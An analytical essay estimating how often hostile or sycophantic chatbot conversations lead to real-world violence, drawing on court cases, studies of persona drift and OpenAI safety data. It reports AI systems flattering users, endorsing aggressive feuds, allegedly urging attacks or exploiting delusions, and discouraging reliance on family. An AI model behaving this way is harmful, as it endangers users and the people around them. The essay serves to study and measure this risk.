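Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Ikner's lawyers have asked for the evidence from it, including anything that might help him on guilt or punishment. The families are seeking damages, the company wants to avoid paying them, and the defence may want to shift some of the blame, so almost everyone who describes ChatGPT's role in the shooting has a reason to overstate or understate it.

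On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request in the Tumbler Ridge cases to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed, and set their release for 8 December. Infobae reports that OpenAI had cited a Canadian police investigation, a US law on stored communications and privacy in British Columbia. The judge allowed weapon-making instructions and one name to be removed. The conversations could show whether ChatGPT merely went along with the user's fantasies or pushed her further. The order doesn't decide whether OpenAI is liable.

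### Why the cases are a poor sample

These cases came to light because violence occurred or nearly did. There is no comparable record of people who wrote similar messages and harmed nobody. Messages like Ikner's would be a useful warning sign if only 20 people had written them, but a very poor one if 200,000 had.

The fact that an attacker used a chatbot also doesn't show that the chatbot made a difference. If half of all adults used chatbots and the chats had no effect on violence, about half of violent adults would still have used one. As more people use chatbots for ordinary things, investigators can learn less from that use about why someone attacked. Isolation could also lead someone both to spend more time with a chatbot and to become more violent.

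Counts of cases have the same problem. Tom's Guide says people have accused ChatGPT of contributing to ten murders or attempted murders, but these include the Gates case, in which prosecutors dropped the charge. McHugh cites a public database that links 19 deaths to AI use in 2025 and the first seven months of 2026. Such figures can show that accusations are accumulating, but not that AI caused the harm. The number could rise because chatbots became more dangerous, because more people used them, or because lawyers and police began checking chat histories more often.

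Most of the recorded chatbot behaviour was also flattery, role-play or compliance. The suits over Gavalas, Soelberg and Gates allege more, such as instructions to attack or false reasons to fear a relative, but no court has tested those claims. A hostile persona might have influenced Ikner more per hour than ChatGPT did, but it would have had only one hour, whereas the people in these cases talked with chatbots for weeks or months. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether a single hostile conversation would have more or less effect than long contact with a flattering model.

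All six cases involved long contact, but they don't show that it is necessary, because long contact is also easier to find. A family that discovers thousands of messages will suspect the chatbot, and a lawyer can build a case on them. If someone had one conversation, deleted it and acted three months later, investigators might never connect the two. A case like the clerk's would be especially hard to find, because a campaign of forged letters would get much less attention than a shooting, and his victims would have no reason to ask about his chat history.

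There are also only six cases. Even if they were a random sample of all harm that follows contact with a chatbot, which they certainly aren't, finding no single-conversation case among them would be compatible with such cases making up as much as 39% of the total (95% confidence limit). The lack of a recorded example is therefore only slight evidence that one conversation can't be enough.

Researchers could learn more by comparing the chat histories of people who became violent with those of people who didn't, matched on age, amount of use and the grievances they expressed. Reviewers who didn't know the outcomes could judge who first raised violence and whether the model discouraged it, went along with it or pushed further. If the two groups' messages were alike but the model's replies differed, that would be some evidence that the replies mattered. OpenAI could also report how many accounts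 it has closed for violent content and, where it can find out, how many of those users later attacked someone. Van Rootselaar was one of them, but the public doesn't know how many others there were.

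## How the chances combine across very many conversations

Recorded cases can't tell us how often a hostile conversation leads to sustained harm, because nobody knows how many similar conversations led to nothing. But we can see what the answer depends on by writing the expected number of cases as a product:

cases a year = *C* × *h* × *d* × *f*

Here *C* is the number of conversations people have with AI models in a year, and *h* is the chance that each one turns hostile. *d* is the share of hostile conversations held with someone disposed to harm others, and *f* is the share of those people who go on to carry out sustained harm.

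Suppose there are 1 billion conversations a week and one in 10 million turns hostile. That gives 5,200 hostile conversations a year. If one in 1,000 of them is with a person disposed to carry out lasting harm, and one in 100 of those people follows through, the result is about 0.05 cases a year, or one every 19 years.

The result is too sensitive to *h*, *d* and *f* to serve as a forecast. If all three were ten times higher, there would be 52 cases a year, and if all three were ten times lower, there would be one in about 19,000 years. The formula also counts people who would have done the same thing without the conversation. To count only the harm that conversations add, *f* has to be the increase in the share who act. Deception needs a separate estimate, because someone deceived into helping needn't be disposed to harm anyone.

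### If hostility is likelier with people disposed to harm

The example assumes that a conversation with a vengeful person is no more likely to turn hostile than a conversation about a spreadsheet. Suppose instead that it is *k* times likelier, while the total number of hostile conversations stays the same. If disposed people have a share *p* of all conversations, their share of the hostile ones is

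*d* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is one in 1,000 and *k* is 100, the share of hostile conversations that are with disposed people is 0.1 / 1.099, or about 9%. That would be about 473 of the 5,200 hostile conversations. If one in 100 of those people followed through, there would be about 4.7 cases a year.

| How many times likelier hostility is with disposed people | Their share of hostile conversations | Cases a year |
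|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correlation) | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 9% | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 26 |

This correlation may be the most important unknown. The overall rate of hostility could be just as uncertain, but knowing it wouldn't help much without knowing who the hostile conversations are with. A company that measured *h*, *p* and *f* perfectly but assumed independence could still be wrong by a factor of 91. It could also halve the number of hostile conversations without preventing any harm, if the ones it eliminated were all with people who would never have acted.

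Counting cases as they occur wouldn't settle the question quickly. At 4.7 cases a year, the chance of a year with none is under 1%, so if every case came to light, a year without any would be strong evidence for a lower rate. But if investigators connected only one case in ten to a chatbot, they would still have a 62% chance of finding none that year.

### Evidence for the correlation

In experiments by Lu and colleagues, simulated users moved models away from the Assistant persona by confiding in them or asking about their inner nature, so a user's state of mind can affect which persona the model adopts.

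But those users were distressed or curious, and none of the four kinds of conversation tested was about revenge. In the examples that went wrong, the models were mostly too agreeable. One promised to be with a lonely user forever and never encouraged them to see other people. That could do a lot of harm, but it doesn't clearly steer the user toward hurting others.

Sharma and colleagues' study of real conversations with Claude provides better evidence. It found at least a moderate potential for distorting users' beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% on software development. If hostility were eight times as likely with disposed people, the illustrative estimate would rise from 0.05 to about 0.4 cases a year. This gives only a sense of scale, because the 8% and 1% compare topics rather than people, and they cover things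 like flattery, moral verdicts on other people and ready-made scripts for messages rather than hostility.

One pattern in the Claude data resembles the clerk's evening. The model judged people the user was in conflict with and praised confrontational tactics with phrases like "kill shot". Users then cited its judgments to justify increasingly aggressive actions against neighbours, relatives, institutions and business opponents. An AI's encouragement evidently reaches some people in the middle of a feud. However, these users had repeatedly asked the model to take their side, so much of the encouragement was probably flattery.

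We can't estimate from the study how often a model turns hostile with people like the clerk. Its first filter removed the conversations that matter most here, those in which the user showed malicious intent. The study was also too small. If one conversation in 10 million is hostile, a random sample of 1.5 million has an 86% chance of containing none.

The correlation could even be negative. If safeguards work well enough, a disposed person could be less likely than others to meet a hostile persona. Developers train models to be especially careful with angry or distressed users, and some now add further measures. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* reports that ChatGPT may become more cautious, even about innocent-looking questions, after signs of possible violence in recent conversations. In the most serious cases, it can end the chat.

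Lu and colleagues tested a different safeguard, which stops a model's internal activity from moving too far from the Assistant. It reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on ability tests. A safeguard like this would mostly affect conversations where models drift, so it could reduce both the correlation and the total.

### Putting in measured values

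Some of the illustrative figures are close to published ones. Sharma and colleagues conservatively assume that a large chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, or 700 million a week, so the billion used above is realistic.

For the share of disposed people, the nearest figures are on users in crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these initial estimates:

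| Sign of crisis or reliance | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

About 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users show signs of possible psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million show signs of suicidal planning, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The categories overlap, and the figures include some false alarms. The suicide figure for messages also covers vaguer signs than the figure for users.

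Being in crisis isn't the same as wanting to hurt someone, and a person can plan revenge calmly. The figure for psychosis and mania is more relevant to deception, since a model might exploit a delusion the user already has, as Gemini allegedly did with Gavalas, but that figure differs by a factor of seven depending on whether we count users or messages.

If we nevertheless use the measured values of 700 million conversations a week and 0.07% for the share of disposed people, the estimate without correlation falls by about half, from 0.05 to about 0.025 cases a year. Making hostility 100 times more likely with those people then raises the estimate nearly a hundredfold, to 2.4 cases a year.

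The other two values are still illustrative. The one in 100 chance of follow-through happens to match McCauley and Moskalenko's rough estimate of how many people with radical opinions ever act on them, but they weren't studying people who had just had a hostile conversation. The one in 10 million chance of hostility is an assumption.

Companies can also change how models respond to people in crisis. OpenAI says an update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 met the standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI ran these tests itself and chose conversations that models were likely to handle badly, so the 8% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

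### How bad each case is

The danger depends on how bad each case is as well as how many there are. If there were 4.7 cases a year like the clerk's, with two victims each, they would directly harm about nine people. That would be terrible for those people, but the total harm would be small compared with that from most causes of crime.

If one case in 10,000 killed a million people, then at 4.7 cases a year, such a catastrophe would happen about once in 2,100 years. These catastrophes would still average 470 deaths a year, which would be almost all of the expected harm. The chance of one in any 20-year period would be about 0.9%, so 20 years without one would be very weak evidence for or against the one-in-10,000 figure.

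Many small harms don't add up to one catastrophe. At this rate, campaigns like the clerk's would take more than 100,000 years to reach a million victims, and most of them would lose jobs and reputations, not their lives. The victims would be spread across many places and years, so courts could clear their names and friends could support them. A catastrophe can overwhelm the hospitals and public services that normally limit the damage, and some losses on that scale might be permanent.

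We also can't work out the number of catastrophes from the number of small cases. Far fewer people want to make a biological weapon than want revenge on a manager, and a far smaller share of them could carry it out. Each kind of harm therefore needs its own values for *d* and *f*.

### What stops people who have started

Some people who set out to do harm don't succeed, because someone stops them or the plan fails. If *f* counts everyone who sets out, we also have to multiply by the share who succeed. Suppose that company review stops 20%, relatives stop 30% of the rest, and half of the remaining plans fail. That leaves 28%, which would reduce 4.7 cases to 1.3. These percentages are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the obstacles are independent. But an isolated person may be more likely to act and less likely to have relatives who notice.

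According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag dangerous conversations, and trained staff read them in context and decide whether to close the account. The company notifies the police if it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but most of its enforcement involves only the user. The company doesn't say how often these measures prevent violence.

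OpenAI now makes far more referrals to the police than it used to. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company previously made about 15 to 30 a year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports more than 200 in three months, but notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. A lower threshold for referral probably explains part of the rise, since OpenAI says it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. These counts don't measure how many attacks were prevented.

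Even when an intervention appears to have worked, we can't easily tell what would have happened without it. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had claimed to have bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. OpenAI may have prevented a murder, or the man may never have been able to carry out his plan.

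Mint also describes a Texas teenager who spent hours role-playing a shooting at his school with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of the building. OpenAI decided not to tell the police, and its employees don't know of any violence by him since. If OpenAI had reported him, the lack of violence could have looked like proof that the report worked.

Several safeguards can fail in the same case. SFist reports in *ChatGPT Has Now Been Used In Two High-Profile, Violent Attacks* (2026) that OpenAI had closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account, and that police had visited her home over mental health concerns and temporarily removed guns.

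The police also seldom ask to see chats in an emergency. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests for user data from authorities and disclosed data in response to one. While an attack is still being planned, the police usually have no reason to look until somebody alerts them.

Relatives may notice a change that a company can't see, but warning systems meant to help them don't always work. Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often warned parents late or not at all when the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested it with conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. A persona can also make relatives less able to help. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, a user with growing delusions mentioned that their family was worried, and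 the model replied that a relative couldn't see what the user saw.

Most of these safeguards would do little about the clerk. A company with a 5% chance of catching any one dangerous conversation would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of 100, if the chances were independent. Forged letters probably wouldn't count as an imminent risk of harm, so OpenAI might close his account without telling anyone. By then he would have saved the calendar. His campaign is more likely to end because his wife finds the letters or the licensing board sees through the first complaint.

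### The measurement that would help most

The most useful figure would be how often a model turns hostile with users who have shown that they want to harm someone. Multiplying it by the number of conversations with such users would give the number of dangerous conversations. We would not need to know the overall rate of hostility or guess at the correlation.

Random sampling is a slow way to find this out. OpenAI already classifies a monthly sample of 1 million ChatGPT messages by subject, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*. Even if each message came from a different conversation and was enough to show whether that conversation was hostile, a rate of one hostile conversation in 10 million would produce only about one example every ten months. Hardly any of those examples would involve a user disposed to cause harm.

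A company could instead search only the conversations in which users express a wish to hurt someone, about 1 million a week in the illustrative example. If hostility were no more likely with these users than with others, the expected number of hostile conversations in a week would be 0.1, so there would probably be none. If it were 100 times more likely, there would be about nine. An automated classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 would add about 100 false alarms, so staff could read every flagged conversation. They would have to judge whether the model had steered the user or followed the user's lead, for example by checking how it replied when the user hesitated.

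This would miss people who hide their intentions, and it wouldn't show what anyone did after closing the chat, so follow-through would still be very uncertain. But a company could do it with data it already has, and if the other illustrative values are about right, the result could rule out either the estimate of 0.05 cases a year or the estimate of 4.7.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* and TecnoAndroid. The report will include data and anonymised cases. The number of police referrals would be less informative than the number of conversations in which users expressed violent intentions, and how often ChatGPT discouraged them, went along with them or urged them on.
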